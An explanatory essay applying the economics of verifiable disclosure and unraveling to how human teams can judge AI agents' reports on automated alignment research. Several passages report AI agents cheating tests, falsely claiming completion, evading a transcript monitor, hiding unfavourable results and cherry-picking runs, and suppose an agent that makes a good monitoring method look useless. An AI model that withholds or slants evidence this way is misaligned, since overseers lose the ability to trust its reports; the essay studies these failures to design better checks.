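# Verifiable disclosure, unraveling and checkable claims in alignment research

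## Judging claims from a better-informed researcher

In the economics of information, verifiable disclosure concerns situations in which one party knows something that another needs to know, can prove at least part of it, and chooses how much to show. The usual examples involve sellers. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a firm offering its shares to the public, whose officers present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast reviewed by their investment bankers, and an impressive demonstration of new technology. In another example, a furnace salesman shows a chart on which one model costs less to own over its lifetime than some competing models. Everything in both presentations may be true, but the seller chose what to include, and a careful buyer would want to know about the furnaces missing from the chart.

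Readers of research are in much the same position. Someone who has worked on a project for months knows which experiments failed, which analyses came out differently on a second try, and how much of the result depends on a lucky choice. The reader has only the paper to go on when deciding whether to build on it. This problem is becoming pressing in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and to find out whether they do, because AI laboratories expect AI systems to do a growing share of that research and to write the reports on it.

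### Sender, receiver and evidence

Economists call the informed party the sender and the less informed party the receiver. The state is what the receiver wants to know, such as a furnace's true running cost or how well a safety method works. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which the sender sends a signal that may be deliberately vague, and the receiver then takes an action that determines how well both of them do. The sender therefore cares what the receiver does and has a reason to slant the report.

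In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) define an equilibrium between a sender who holds evidence and a receiver who must act. The sender knows the state and picks whichever available report leads to the action it likes best. The receiver reads the report and takes the best action given what it then believes. Those beliefs must give no weight to any state the evidence rules out, and they must match how senders actually behave. Suppose every salesman with an efficient furnace quotes its fuel use and no salesman with a wasteful one does. If a buyer hears no figure and still thinks the furnace is probably average, the buyer's beliefs do not match how salesmen behave, so this is not an equilibrium.

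A game can have several equilibria, and an equilibrium need not be a good outcome. In these models, neither side makes binding promises. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, notes that more outcomes become possible if the receiver can commit in advance to a rule for responding to reports, or if the sender can commit to a disclosure policy. A laboratory that could bind itself or its agents would therefore face a different and often easier problem.

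Verifiable evidence, also called hard evidence, is evidence that the sender can withhold but cannot fake. Ali and colleagues take their formal version from two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Milgrom. A message is a set of possible states, and the sender may send any set as long as it contains the true one. The sender can be exact by naming only the true state, be vague by naming a wide range, or in effect stay silent by naming every state. For example, a driver with two accidents on record can show an insurer the record, prove only that the number is below five, or show nothing, but cannot prove that the number is zero.

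Cheap talk, by contrast, consists of claims that take no effort or money to make and that nobody can check. Wolitzky distinguishes the two by the messages available to the sender. Under cheap talk these are the same in every state, so the seller of a bad furnace can say whatever the seller of a good one can, while with hard evidence the truth limits what the sender can send. Cheap talk can still carry information if the two sides want similar things, as when a patient tells a doctor where it hurts. But there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores the messages and the sender therefore has no reason to make them informative. If the sender wants the receiver to say yes in every state, as a salesman does, no equilibrium is informative.

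### The plan to automate alignment research

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, outlines a version of the plan to automate alignment research that draws on several earlier proposals. Developers first build AI agents that plan, run and write up research with little human help, and confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents write code, run experiments, design evaluations and attack models to find their weaknesses. People and agents then use the results to assess whether the next generation of agents is safe. If the assessment is good enough, the developers deploy that generation, which helps study the one after it. People hand over primary responsibility once the agents outperform them at every relevant task.

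Under the plan, Agent 0 supplies evidence about Agent 1, Agent 1 about Agent 2, and so on up to systems far more capable than any person. The hope is that each gap in capability is small enough for the weaker agent to manage. Each step produces an overall safety assessment, a single judgement of how likely the new system is to be safe, based on many pieces of evidence. People do less as the agents become more capable. Early on, they choose the targets and put the assessment together themselves. Bowkis and colleagues expect them to later act more like a funding body that reads what its grant holders send in.

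OpenAI reported in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that by its own measurements it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal, for March 2028, is an automated AI researcher to work on both deep learning and alignment. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. They also intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. By mid-August, though, the research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Running time is a poor measure of useful output, but somebody has to judge whatever the agents produce.

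The case for automating alignment research is mostly about speed. In *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic says it wants this automation so that safety work can keep pace as AI begins to build itself, but concedes that measuring the success of such research is extremely hard.

An AI agent can be an unreliable source on its own work even if it has no hidden objective. Developers train these systems partly on human ratings, which makes highly rated kinds of output more common. When raters can't tell real success from apparent success, training rewards the appearance of success, even if the agent has no plan to deceive them. Saying that such an agent "wants" the team to believe it just means that its reports lean toward whatever earns a good response, which is all the economic theory requires of a sender.

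Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own figures. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These rates do not carry over to ordinary work, because the only honest report on an impossible task is failure. But such tasks do isolate the case that matters here, where the truthful report is unwelcome.

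Developers also train for honesty, and a team could ask an honest agent how good its results are. Wolitzky notes that a fully revealing equilibrium exists even under cheap talk if sender and receiver rank the possible actions in the same way in every state. But whether an AI system shares its developers' aims is one of the things alignment research has to find out, so a team that relies on shared aims when reading the agent's reports is assuming what the research is meant to test.

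### An agent reports on its own method

Suppose an AI research agent has devised a training method meant to make a language model less deceptive, and writes a report on it for a human team. The method's true quality is a whole number from 1 to 5. At 1, the trained model deceives as much as before and has perhaps become better at passing tests for deception. At 5, it stays honest even in situations that no test covered. The team chooses how much to rely on the method, on the same scale, and does best when its reliance matches the quality. Relying too little wastes a good method, and relying too much may put a deceptive model into use. When the team is unsure, it sets reliance at the average quality it expects, so if it thinks all five grades are equally likely and learns nothing more, it chooses 3. The agent does better the more the team relies on the method, whatever the quality.

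Suppose first that the report is cheap talk, so an agent with a method of any quality can write "this is a 5". If the team believed this report, every agent would write it, so the team cannot believe it. Cleverer wording does not help, because if two reports led to different levels of reliance, every agent would send the one that led to more. Reliance therefore stays at 3, which is too low for the best method and far too high for the worst.

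A smaller conflict of interest does less damage. Suppose the agent wants reliance to exceed the true quality by a fixed margin, and does worse the further reliance is from that target in either direction. If the margin is at most half a grade, honest reports remain credible, because an agent with a 2 that claimed a 3 would overshoot its target by at least as much as honesty undershoots it. At three quarters of a grade, they are no longer credible. An agent with a 1 wants reliance of 1.75, and claiming a 2 brings it closer to that than the truth does. (Wolitzky works through a case with the same proportions.) The agent can still credibly make a coarser report, either "it is a 1" or "it is better than a 1". The team responds with reliance of 1 or 3.5 respectively, and no agent gains by switching reports.

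Comparisons can also be credible. Wolitzky's lecture gives an example, from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller gains equally from selling either, and merely saying which is better raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same reasoning, an agent offering two methods might be believable about which is better even when it is not believable about how good either one is. The result is fragile because it relies on the seller being exactly indifferent between the two messages. Wolitzky suspects that even a slight preference for selling one good would determine which message the seller sends.

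Now suppose the agent has hard evidence, such as complete test records that it cannot alter. If quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, there are 31 statements of the form "the quality is one of these numbers", and 16 of them are true of a method with quality 3. The agent can prove any of the 16, such as "exactly 3", "at least 2" or "anything from 1 to 5", but it cannot prove "at least 4". Sixteen statements are also true of a method with quality 5, and eight of those are true of both methods. "At least 3" is one of the eight, so a team that receives only this proof has to work out why the agent proved nothing more precise.

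The example assumes that the agent knows exactly how good its method is and that records of the right kind exist. The first assumption is optimistic, because Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents trained on fallible human judgement will make mistakes that neither the agents nor their reviewers notice.

A real experiment comes close to this set-up. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devise training methods against ten alignment failures. One of these was deception, where a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. The agents cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the project's human researchers, and they produced far more methods than anyone could check by rerunning them. So each method came with a short paper, which the agent had to write before training began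 and could not change once the results were in. A separate program tested each trained model and returned the result, so the agents did not score their own work. The program also kept one benchmark hidden from them.

Chen and colleagues turned the score into hard evidence, but they did not, and could not, do the same for the quality of the method. They point out that their benchmarks are only proxies for how a model misbehaves in real use, and that they did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, so even a perfect score would not prove that the method's quality is a 5. A monitor that reviewed the agents' transcripts afterwards led to confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%), and none of the cheating attempts became a method that the paper reports. That rate excludes any cheating the monitor missed. Chen and colleagues add that these agents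 were not trying hard to escape detection, and that a more reward-seeking agent could cherry-pick its runs.

Grossman and Milgrom found conditions under which a receiver who assumes the worst about any missing evidence learns everything the sender knows. The human team still has to work out when evidence that a sender can withhold but not fake reveals the truth, and which products of alignment research, among formal proofs, experiments and conceptual arguments, supply such evidence.

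## How skepticism forces full disclosure

The AI research agent from the earlier example still has a training method with a quality from 1 to 5, each grade equally likely, but it now also has complete test records that it cannot alter. For now, it can either show the team the whole record, which proves the exact quality, or show nothing. The team still sets its reliance at the quality it expects, and the agent still benefits when the team relies more on the method.

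Suppose the team expects agents of every quality to stay silent. Silence then carries no information, so the team responds to it with reliance of 3, the average quality. But an agent with a 4 or 5 could get reliance of 4 or 5 by showing its record, so it speaks. The remaining 1s, 2s and 3s average 2, so the 3s speak as well. That leaves the 1s and 2s, who average 1.5, so the 2s speak too. Only an agent with a 1 has nothing to gain by showing its record, so a team that receives no record can conclude that the quality is 1.

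Economists call this chain of steps unraveling. It doesn't have to take any time, because both sides can work through them before the agent reports anything. An agent with a 1 can stay silent, since it gets reliance of 1 whether or not it shows its record, and the team learns the truth either way.

The chain keeps going because, in any group of silent agents whose qualities differ, the best one is above the group's average and so has a reason to show its record. This holds even when most methods are known to be good. Suppose nine in ten are 5s and the rest fall evenly across the other four grades. If every agent is silent, the team chooses 4.75, so an agent with a 5 gains a quarter of a grade by showing its record. Once the 5s have done so, the average among the silent agents drops to 2.5, and the chain runs down to 1 as before. But if showing the record lowered an agent's payoff by even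 a third of a grade, the 5s would stay silent and the chain would never start.

### Reading a vague report

An agent can usually disclose only part of what it knows. In the fuller version of the example, an agent with a 3 can send any of 16 true messages, from "exactly 3" to "anything from 1 to 5". Full disclosure is supported by skepticism, the rule that the team assumes the worst quality consistent with the message. A skeptical team takes "at least 3" to mean 3, "2 or 5" to mean 2, and "anything from 1 to 5" to mean 1.

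Since every message must include the truth, an agent whose method is a 3 cannot send one whose lowest number is above 3. Four of its 16 possible messages have 3 as their lowest number ("exactly 3", "3 or 4", "3 or 5" and "at least 3"), and the team responds to each with a reliance of 3. The other twelve include a 1 or a 2 and lead to less reliance. The agent therefore does best by proving that its method is no worse than a 3, and the team correctly infers that it is exactly a 3. The same holds for every other grade.

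The team can reason this way without having a low opinion of AI agents, because it only has to ask why an agent that could have proved a higher floor did not.

### The general result

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart used this reasoning in a 1980 paper on disclosure laws and takeover bids, and Grossman applied it to warranties in 1981. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) applied it to a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He may report or conceal any of them but cannot misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can watch a demonstration or the law forbids false advertising. The buyer decides how much to buy, and the salesman's commission rises with the quantity. Milgrom proves that the salesman discloses everything relevant to the buyer's decision, and that the buyer suspects that any withheld data is unfavourable.

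Suppose that the sender's payoff rises with the receiver's belief about the state, that the sender can prove any true claim, and that the receiver believes the worst state consistent with the message. Then no sender gains by proving less than it could, and the receiver learns the state. This shows that full disclosure is one equilibrium. Milgrom's proof also rules out every equilibrium in which the salesman hides something relevant, without assuming that the buyer is skeptical.

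His proof compares averages, and the five grades illustrate it. Any agent could prove its quality exactly and receive matching reliance, so in equilibrium an agent with a 1 gets at least 1, an agent with a 2 gets at least 2, and so on up to 5. The team responds to each message with the average quality of the agents who send it, so reliance averaged over all the agents must equal the average quality, which is 3. The five amounts of reliance therefore add up to 15. The five minimums also add up to 15, so no agent can get more than its own quality. If an agent with a 2 got more than 2, some other agent would get less than it could prove, and that agent would prove its quality instead.

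Full disclosure can fail if, as in the babbling outcome of cheap talk, the buyer ignores every report and the salesman makes none worth reading. This is an equilibrium in the loosest sense, since neither gains by changing course alone. Milgrom finds it unnatural because a buyer would be unlikely to ignore precise and relevant proof. He excludes it by requiring the buyer to act on any report in the buyer's own interest, as Ali and colleagues do in their definition of equilibrium. The outcome is more plausible for a human team that has thousands of reports to get through and has settled on a default level of trust before opening any.

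### What the argument needs

The chain depends on the receiver knowing that the evidence exists. Milgrom explicitly assumes that the buyer can verify both facts about the product and a statement like "I have reported everything I know", so the buyer always notices when the salesman holds something back. If the sender might have nothing to show, silence has an innocent explanation. Rappoport (2018), in *Evidence and Skepticism in Verifiable Disclosure Games*, proves that a receiver who expects the sender to hold more evidence responds less favourably to every message. He connects this with the "CSI effect", the finding that jurors who know more about forensics expect more hard evidence from the prosecution and convict less readily. Similarly, a team has good reason to be suspicious of a missing result if it knows its software logs every run an agent makes, and much less reason if the agent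 could have run tests that left no trace.

Full disclosure also depends on what senders can prove. *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990) studies players who can make certifiable statements before a game begins, and gives sufficient conditions for them to reveal everything. The condition on evidence is that each type of sender (a sender in a particular state) can prove that it is not a worse type. It need not prove that it is not a better type, because a skeptical receiver will assume so anyway.

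A test that is too easy breaks this condition. Suppose the agent's tests can prove a quality of 1, 2 or "at least 3", but cannot distinguish 3, 4 and 5. Agents with a 3, 4 or 5 then all show the same perfect score, and the team responds with their average, 4. Unraveling still works below 3, so the team still treats silence as a 1. But it grades the agent with a 5 one point too low and the agent with a 3 one point too high. Skepticism cannot fix this, because a team that read every perfect score as a 3 would be wrong two times in three.

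Proof must also place little or no burden on the agent. If showing the record is as bad for the agent as losing 0.6 of a grade of reliance, an agent with a 2 will stay silent, because disclosing would raise it only half a grade above the average of 1.5. Unraveling then stops one step before full disclosure.

For skepticism to force full disclosure, the receiver must know what the sender wants. Suppose half of all agents want the team to rely on a method as much as possible, half want it to rely as little as possible, and the team cannot tell them apart. Each agent can show its whole record or nothing, and the team responds to silence with 3. The first kind of agent hides its 1s and 2s, and the second kind hides its 4s and 5s. The hidden grades average 3, so the team's response is correct and nobody has a reason to change. This is a simple case of a problem that Rappoport analyses, in which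 the receiver does not know whether the sender prefers higher or lower actions. An AI agent that wanted a good monitoring method to look useless, so that its developers would not adopt it, would be of the second kind.

Sometimes the sender's aim is known but proof does not help the sender. Ali and colleagues give the case of a shopper who can prove to a monopolist how much a product is worth to them. The monopolist would then charge exactly that much, so the shopper gains nothing by being precise. Ali and colleagues show that such games have a wide range of equilibria, from full disclosure to none. The agent in the example is different because the higher the team believes its grade to be, the more the team relies on it. This assumes that the team can adjust how much it relies on the agent, which it cannot do if its only choice is yes or no.

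Finally, the receiver has to understand the evidence and reason correctly about its absence. Economists can test whether people do this.

### Do people draw the inference?

Voluntary disclosure in real markets is usually far from complete. Many grocery products carried no nutrition information until the law required it, and a study of the salad-dressing market is one of the standard references on this. Many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades unless they had to. Film companies tend not to show their weaker films to critics before release, and box-office data suggest that audiences do not fully infer the lower quality. These examples don't isolate the cause, however. A restaurant might not post its grade because its owner never thought about it, or because customers already know the place.

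Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, therefore tested the question in a laboratory, where they could rule out other explanations. The figures below come from the 2018 revision of their working paper of the same title, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015). They had 324 people, mostly undergraduates, play 45 rounds of the game in pairs that changed from round to round. In each round a computer drew a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and showed it to the sender, who could report it to the receiver or skip. Reports had to be truthful, and both players knew this. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of a half. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was to the number, and senders earned more the higher the guess.

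If the players had reasoned as the theory requires, senders would have reported every number from 2 to 5, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever they heard nothing. There were three kinds of session. In the first, players kept the same role throughout and got no feedback after each round. In the second, they changed roles at random, again without feedback. In the third, they changed roles and learned after each round the secret number, the receiver's guess and their own earnings.

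| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11.0% | 10.7% | 11.2% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42.0% | 42.6% | 50.2% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 81.8% | 77.9% | 84.8% |
| Senders who reported a 4 | 94.5% | 92.6% | 95.6% |
| Senders who reported a 5 | 96.8% | 92.9% | 94.9% |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
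| Average number behind the silence | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |

Across all sessions, senders reported more than 80% of their 3s and 44.5% of their 2s, so unraveling was mostly complete but stopped at 2. In the sessions without feedback, senders did better by hiding a 2, because receivers who heard nothing guessed 2.24 or 2.28 on average. When Jin and colleagues asked senders in these sessions what receivers guessed after silence, their answers averaged 2.27 and 2.14, close to the actual guesses.

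The receivers made the mistake, and Jin and colleagues rule out several explanations for it. Receivers understood the basic task, because their guesses were nearly right when the sender did report. Higher stakes did not help, since receivers lost about the same share of what they could have earned in a final task with ten times the pay. Experience as a sender did not help either, and people who were shrewd about hiding a 2 were too trusting when someone else hid one. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues asked the players who had received no feedback how often senders had reported a 2. Their average answer was about 27%, but the real figure was about 42%. They underestimated how willing senders were to report a low number, so they assumed that too many of the silent senders had 2s and 3s. A version with ten numbers instead of five produced the same pattern.

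Always guessing 1 would have been too harsh in these sessions, however. The hidden numbers averaged between 1.7 and 1.8 without feedback, so a receiver who believed the worst would have been 0.7 to 0.8 too low on average, while the actual receivers were about 0.5 too high. Believing the worst is only accurate once senders expect it and disclose accordingly. A receiver who meets a different anonymous sender each round loses by being too harsh and sees almost none of the later disclosure that harshness encourages. A team that works with the same AI agent for months is more likely to see it, particularly if the team's verdicts feed into the agent's later training.

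### What feedback changed

Receivers who got feedback started out much like the others. In the first 15 rounds they guessed 2.19 on average after silence, while the hidden numbers averaged 1.90. In the last 15 rounds they guessed 1.50 and the hidden numbers averaged 1.46, so the error had almost disappeared. Without feedback, the error in those last rounds was still 0.6 with fixed roles and 0.4 with changing roles. Jin and colleagues also found that receivers who learned they had guessed too high guessed lower the next time a sender stayed silent. Senders in turn reported their 2s more and more often as the rounds went by.

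General information did not have this effect. After the 45 rounds, Jin and colleagues showed the players in the changing-role sessions how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number. The players could all have worked out the right guess from this table, but in five more rounds their guesses after silence were no lower than before. Their earlier learning had come from seeing the number that a particular sender had just hidden.

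Jin and colleagues expect voluntary disclosure to work fairly well for qualities that buyers discover at once, such as whether a cereal is crunchy, and badly for qualities like the fat in a salad dressing or the state of a restaurant kitchen. Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, cite some historical support for the role of learning, from a study of the American streetcar industry in the 1890s in which disclosure increased as people learned.

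Someone who reads research reports is closer to the diner than to the cereal buyer. If an agent leaves out an unfavourable test and the method later disappoints, the team may not find out for months, and may never connect the failure with the missing test. A team could create its own feedback by judging a sample of reports as usual and then checking the agent's full logs for what each report left out. The experiment suggests that the team would have to make this comparison report by report, since the players learned nothing from the summary table. But the players got feedback after every round, on a single indisputable number. Jin and colleagues did not test whether people would learn as much from occasionally checking logs that take hours to interpret.

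Senders may disclose more if they expect scrutiny, even when receivers are no more skeptical. Farina and Leccese repeated the game with a second secret number, so that a sender could report both, one or neither. A receiver who sees one number and a blank should find it easier to be suspicious of the blank. Senders expected this, and they reported 33.4% of their 1s and 2s, up from 16.5%. But receivers did not become more skeptical. They still guessed about 3 for a hidden number, which is the average of all five numbers and so what they would guess if they had learned nothing from the blank. The extra disclosure came from the senders' mistaken belief that receivers would be more skeptical. Senders probably would not hold that belief for long if receivers never became so.

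There is less evidence on AI systems as senders and receivers. Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026), in *Verification Required*, had language models play these roles in simulated job applications, insurance claims and used-car listings. With Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver, they compared a version where nobody could check any claim with one where the receiver learned the truth about every attribute the sender chose to state. When claims were checkable, the sender largely stopped making things up and left out unfavourable attributes instead. The receiver's estimates were also most accurate in this version.

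The models were not very skeptical receivers. In the main tournament, which had five models and claims that receivers could only partly check, Mahmud and colleagues measured how far below average receivers rated the attributes that senders omitted, where zero means the receiver assumed the average. Scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.10 in the smaller version of the game. In the larger version, three of the five models scored between -0.02 and zero, even though senders omitted at least half of the attributes, weighted by importance. Some of this leniency was reasonable, because each claim lowered the sender's payoff and an omission did not always mean bad news. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may well reason better about omissions.

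## When silence or vagueness does not give the sender away

The receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment knew that the sender had seen a number, so silence could only mean that the sender preferred not to report it. Readers of research usually don't know whether there is a result to report. An agent that reports nothing about a test may be hiding a bad result, but its run may also have crashed, or it may never have thought of the test. Readers are then right not to assume the worst, so bad results can stay hidden even when both sides reason perfectly.

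To work out how much stays hidden, suppose the quality of the agent's method is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the evidence is a single record that proves the exact quality. A team that learns nothing sets its reliance at 0.5.

### Nothing to show

Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) gives two explanations of why managers withhold news whose disclosure would not hurt their firm's earnings. In the explanation that became a standard model, investors don't know whether the manager has any news, and a manager without news cannot prove having none.

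Let p be the probability that the agent has a record, and suppose that agents withhold any record showing a quality below some cutoff t. Two groups are then silent. A share 1 − p of all agents have nothing to show, and their methods average 0.5. A share pt are hiding a result between 0 and t, and theirs average t/2. The team's best estimate after silence is therefore

((1 − p)/2 + pt²/2) / (1 − p + pt).

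An agent whose quality is exactly t must do equally well by speaking and by staying silent, so this estimate has to equal t. Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p.

| Chance that the agent has a record | Cutoff, and reliance after silence | Share of agents who are silent | Share of silent agents who are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|---|
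| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 80% | 0.31 | 45% | 55% |
| 95% | 0.18 | 22% | 78% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

An agent with a bad result can stay silent and be mistaken for one whose run crashed. If half of all agents have records, an agent that knows its method is worth 0.1 gets reliance of 0.41 by saying nothing. Agents whose runs did crash also get 0.41, although their methods are worth 0.5 on average. Assuming the worst would not fix this, because a team that treated every silent agent's method as worth 0 would be 0.41 too low on average.

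The cutoff falls slowly as evidence becomes more common, reaching 0.05 only when the team is 99.7% sure that a record exists. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) prove for a wide range of distributions that a sender who is more likely to have evidence discloses more. They also show that the equilibrium estimate after silence is the lowest that any cutoff could justify. When p is one half, a team that doesn't know its agents' cutoff can therefore still be sure that the cases in which they stay silent are worth at least 0.41 on average.

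Automatic logs address the problem directly, because they record crashed runs and so let an agent prove that it has no result to report. They help less when an agent never looked for a flaw, since not looking leaves no entry in the log.

Punishing concealment also helps. Kartik and colleagues mention the $70 million fine that American regulators imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. If half of all agents have records and hiding one carries an expected penalty of 0.1, in the same units as reliance, the cutoff drops from 0.41 to 0.32. An expected penalty of 0.25 lowers it to 0.19. Full disclosure requires an expected penalty of 0.5, however common records are, because once nobody hides anything, the team rightly treats silence as innocent and values it at 0.5. An agent with a worthless method would gain that much by hiding its record. If the team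 catches only one concealment in ten, the actual penalty must be ten times the expected one.

Outside news can also lead agents to disclose results they had hidden. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, point out that investors sometimes learn bad news from another source, and managers then produce information showing that things are not as bad as feared, which they must have been withholding. Suppose again that half of all agents have records, and that an agent with a quality of 0.3 has kept quiet. Another laboratory then shows that the method's quality is below 0.5. This halves the range of possible qualities, and the value of silence falls from 0.41 to 0.21. The agent now does better to disclose its record, which reveals that it had one all along.

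An agent whose aims are close to the team's hides different results. Suppose it wants reliance to exceed the true quality by only 0.05, and does worse the further reliance is from that target. If it has records half the time, silence now leads to reliance of 0.495, and the agent hides results between 0.395 and 0.495. It reports a quality of 0.1, because silence would bring far more reliance than it wants. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken find a general version of this result in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (2017). A manager who only wants a high share price withholds extremely bad news, while one whose interests roughly match the investors' discloses extremely bad news and withholds moderately bad news. Full revelation is not an equilibrium in either case. By the same logic, a mostly well-meaning agent would report disasters more reliably than mediocre results.

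Sometimes the receiver knows that evidence exists but not how much. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) describes hedge funds that trade with internal money before they open to outside investors. The investors don't know when this trading began, so a manager can leave out early losses by pretending that it began later. Managers in Jiang's model still show some early losses, because if every fund with a poor history showed nothing, an empty record would look so bad that the funds with less poor histories would do better to disclose them. An agent that restarts an experiment several times could likewise leave out early runs, and a dated note of the first start, made before any results come in, would prevent this.

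### What disclosure costs

Suppose now that every agent has a record and the team knows it, but showing the record costs the agent an amount c. Kartik and colleagues give the example of a drinks company that would reveal its recipe by listing its ingredients. In alignment research, publishing the prompts that got past a model's safeguards could help attackers, and describing a training method in full could help a competitor. An agent with a fixed budget of computing time may have to use some of it to put the record into a form others can check.

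If the team took silence to mean 0, an agent would disclose whenever its quality was above c. The silent agents would then average c/2, so disclosure would be worth its cost only above 1.5c. That raises the silent agents' average again, so the cutoff moves to 1.75c and keeps rising until it settles at 2c, where silence is worth c. With a cost of 0.1, agents hide every quality below 0.2, and with a cost of 0.3, every quality below 0.6. Once the cost is above one half, nobody discloses. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 paper on discretionary disclosure made this the second standard explanation of silence.

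A small disclosure cost c leaves the team with little uncertainty, because it can still infer from an agent's silence that the quality of its method is below 2c. If c is 0.1, the team's estimate for a silent agent is off by at most 0.1. By contrast, an agent with no record to show might have a method of any quality.

Unraveling also depends on how the cost of disclosure varies with quality. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) shows that full disclosure remains an equilibrium as long as the cost never exceeds the value of what the sender reveals. Suppose an agent's disclosure cost is 30% of its method's quality. If all agents below some cutoff were silent, their average quality would be half the cutoff, but the best of them could get 70% of the cutoff by disclosing. Disclosure therefore unravels completely, even though the best agents face a cost of 0.3. A fixed cost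 of only 0.1 would keep agents below 0.2 silent.

Bertomeu and colleagues treat a sender without evidence as one whose cost of disclosure is infinite, which makes Dye's model and Verrecchia's two cases of a single theory. In the general version, each sender has its own cost, which the receiver doesn't know. They fitted this version to managers' earnings forecasts and found that costs were high on average and varied considerably. Many of the forecasts were bad news, which a fixed and known cost cannot explain.

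The remedy is to lower the cost of disclosure or have someone else bear it. Because the cutoff is 2c, any reduction in c lowers the cutoff by twice as much. If the cost comes from competitors or attackers seeing the record, having an inspector read it in confidence removes most of that cost. If it comes from the effort of documentation, the team can have its own software produce the record.

### Tests that nobody runs

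In Dye's model, chance determines who has evidence, but an agent that runs its own experiments can choose whether to get it. Suppose a test reveals the exact quality but lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05, and the team cannot see whether the agent has run it. If the team expected no agent to test, it would estimate the quality at 0.5 when an agent stayed silent. An agent could then test in secret, show any result above 0.5 and hide the rest. It would get 0.75 on average in the good half of cases and 0.5 in the other half, or 0.625 overall, a gain of 0.125 before subtracting the 0.05. If the team read silence less favourably, testing would be even more attractive. Every agent therefore tests, and the team knows it, so silence has no innocent explanation and disclosure unravels completely.

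If a new rule requires agents to report every result, and they obey it, silence means that the agent ran no test, so the team reads it as 0.5. Testing also yields 0.5 on average but lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05, so no agent tests. A duty to disclose can therefore stop agents from producing results at all, an effect that Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite analysed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985). Kartik and colleagues note that one can treat such a duty as an infinitely large penalty for concealment.

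Letting the team see whether an agent has tested does not solve the problem either. If the team sees that the agent has not tested, it has no reason to suspect the agent of hiding anything, so silence is again worth 0.5. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) contains a general version of this result, in which disclosure is costly and the receiver observes how the sender gathers evidence. In one equilibrium, the sender learns nothing and discloses nothing, and the receiver is worse off than if it could not observe the evidence gathering.

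If the team would reject an untested method, the agent has to test it to have any chance of approval. If the team would go ahead anyway, a test can only hurt the agent's chances. A duty to disclose results is therefore most likely to backfire when the team is already inclined to proceed, and the rule then has to require the test as well as the report. The team can make the test a condition of using the method, or run the test itself, as a separate program did in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

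### Yes-or-no decisions

Suppose next that the team can only approve or reject a method, and approves it when its expected quality is at least 0.6. Every agent again has a free and complete record, and the team knows this. If each agent proved its exact quality, the team would approve 40% of the methods.

But suppose every agent with a quality of 0.2 or more proves only that its quality is at least 0.2. Qualities between 0.2 and 1 average 0.6, so the team approves all of these agents' methods. That is 80% of all methods, and half of those approved are below the team's bar. Disclosure does not unravel, because an agent with a quality of 0.9 is already approved and gains nothing by distinguishing itself from an agent with a quality of 0.2.

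*Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova, 2022) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Each defendant's degree of guilt is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%, and the judge wants to convict those who are at least 70% guilty. With full information she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor instead proves "at least 40% guilty" whenever that is true, and she convicts 60%. Titova proves that in yes-or-no decisions of this kind, a sender with verifiable evidence can do as well as one that could commit in advance to any disclosure policy. The result depends on guilt having many degrees. If defendants were simply guilty or innocent, the only vague statement would be "could be either", and the prosecutor could say that about everyone.

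Full disclosure, or at least as much of it as the decision requires, is still an equilibrium. In it, the team approves only when the evidence rules out every quality below 0.6, and treats any looser claim as coming from a method below that bar. Agents whose methods are 0.6 or better can meet this demand without any loss, so they do. The claim "at least 0.2" then comes only from agents who cannot meet it, and the team is right to reject it. The team also loses nothing while the agents adjust, because the methods behind "at least 0.2" average exactly 0.6, so approving them all was no better for the team than rejecting everything.

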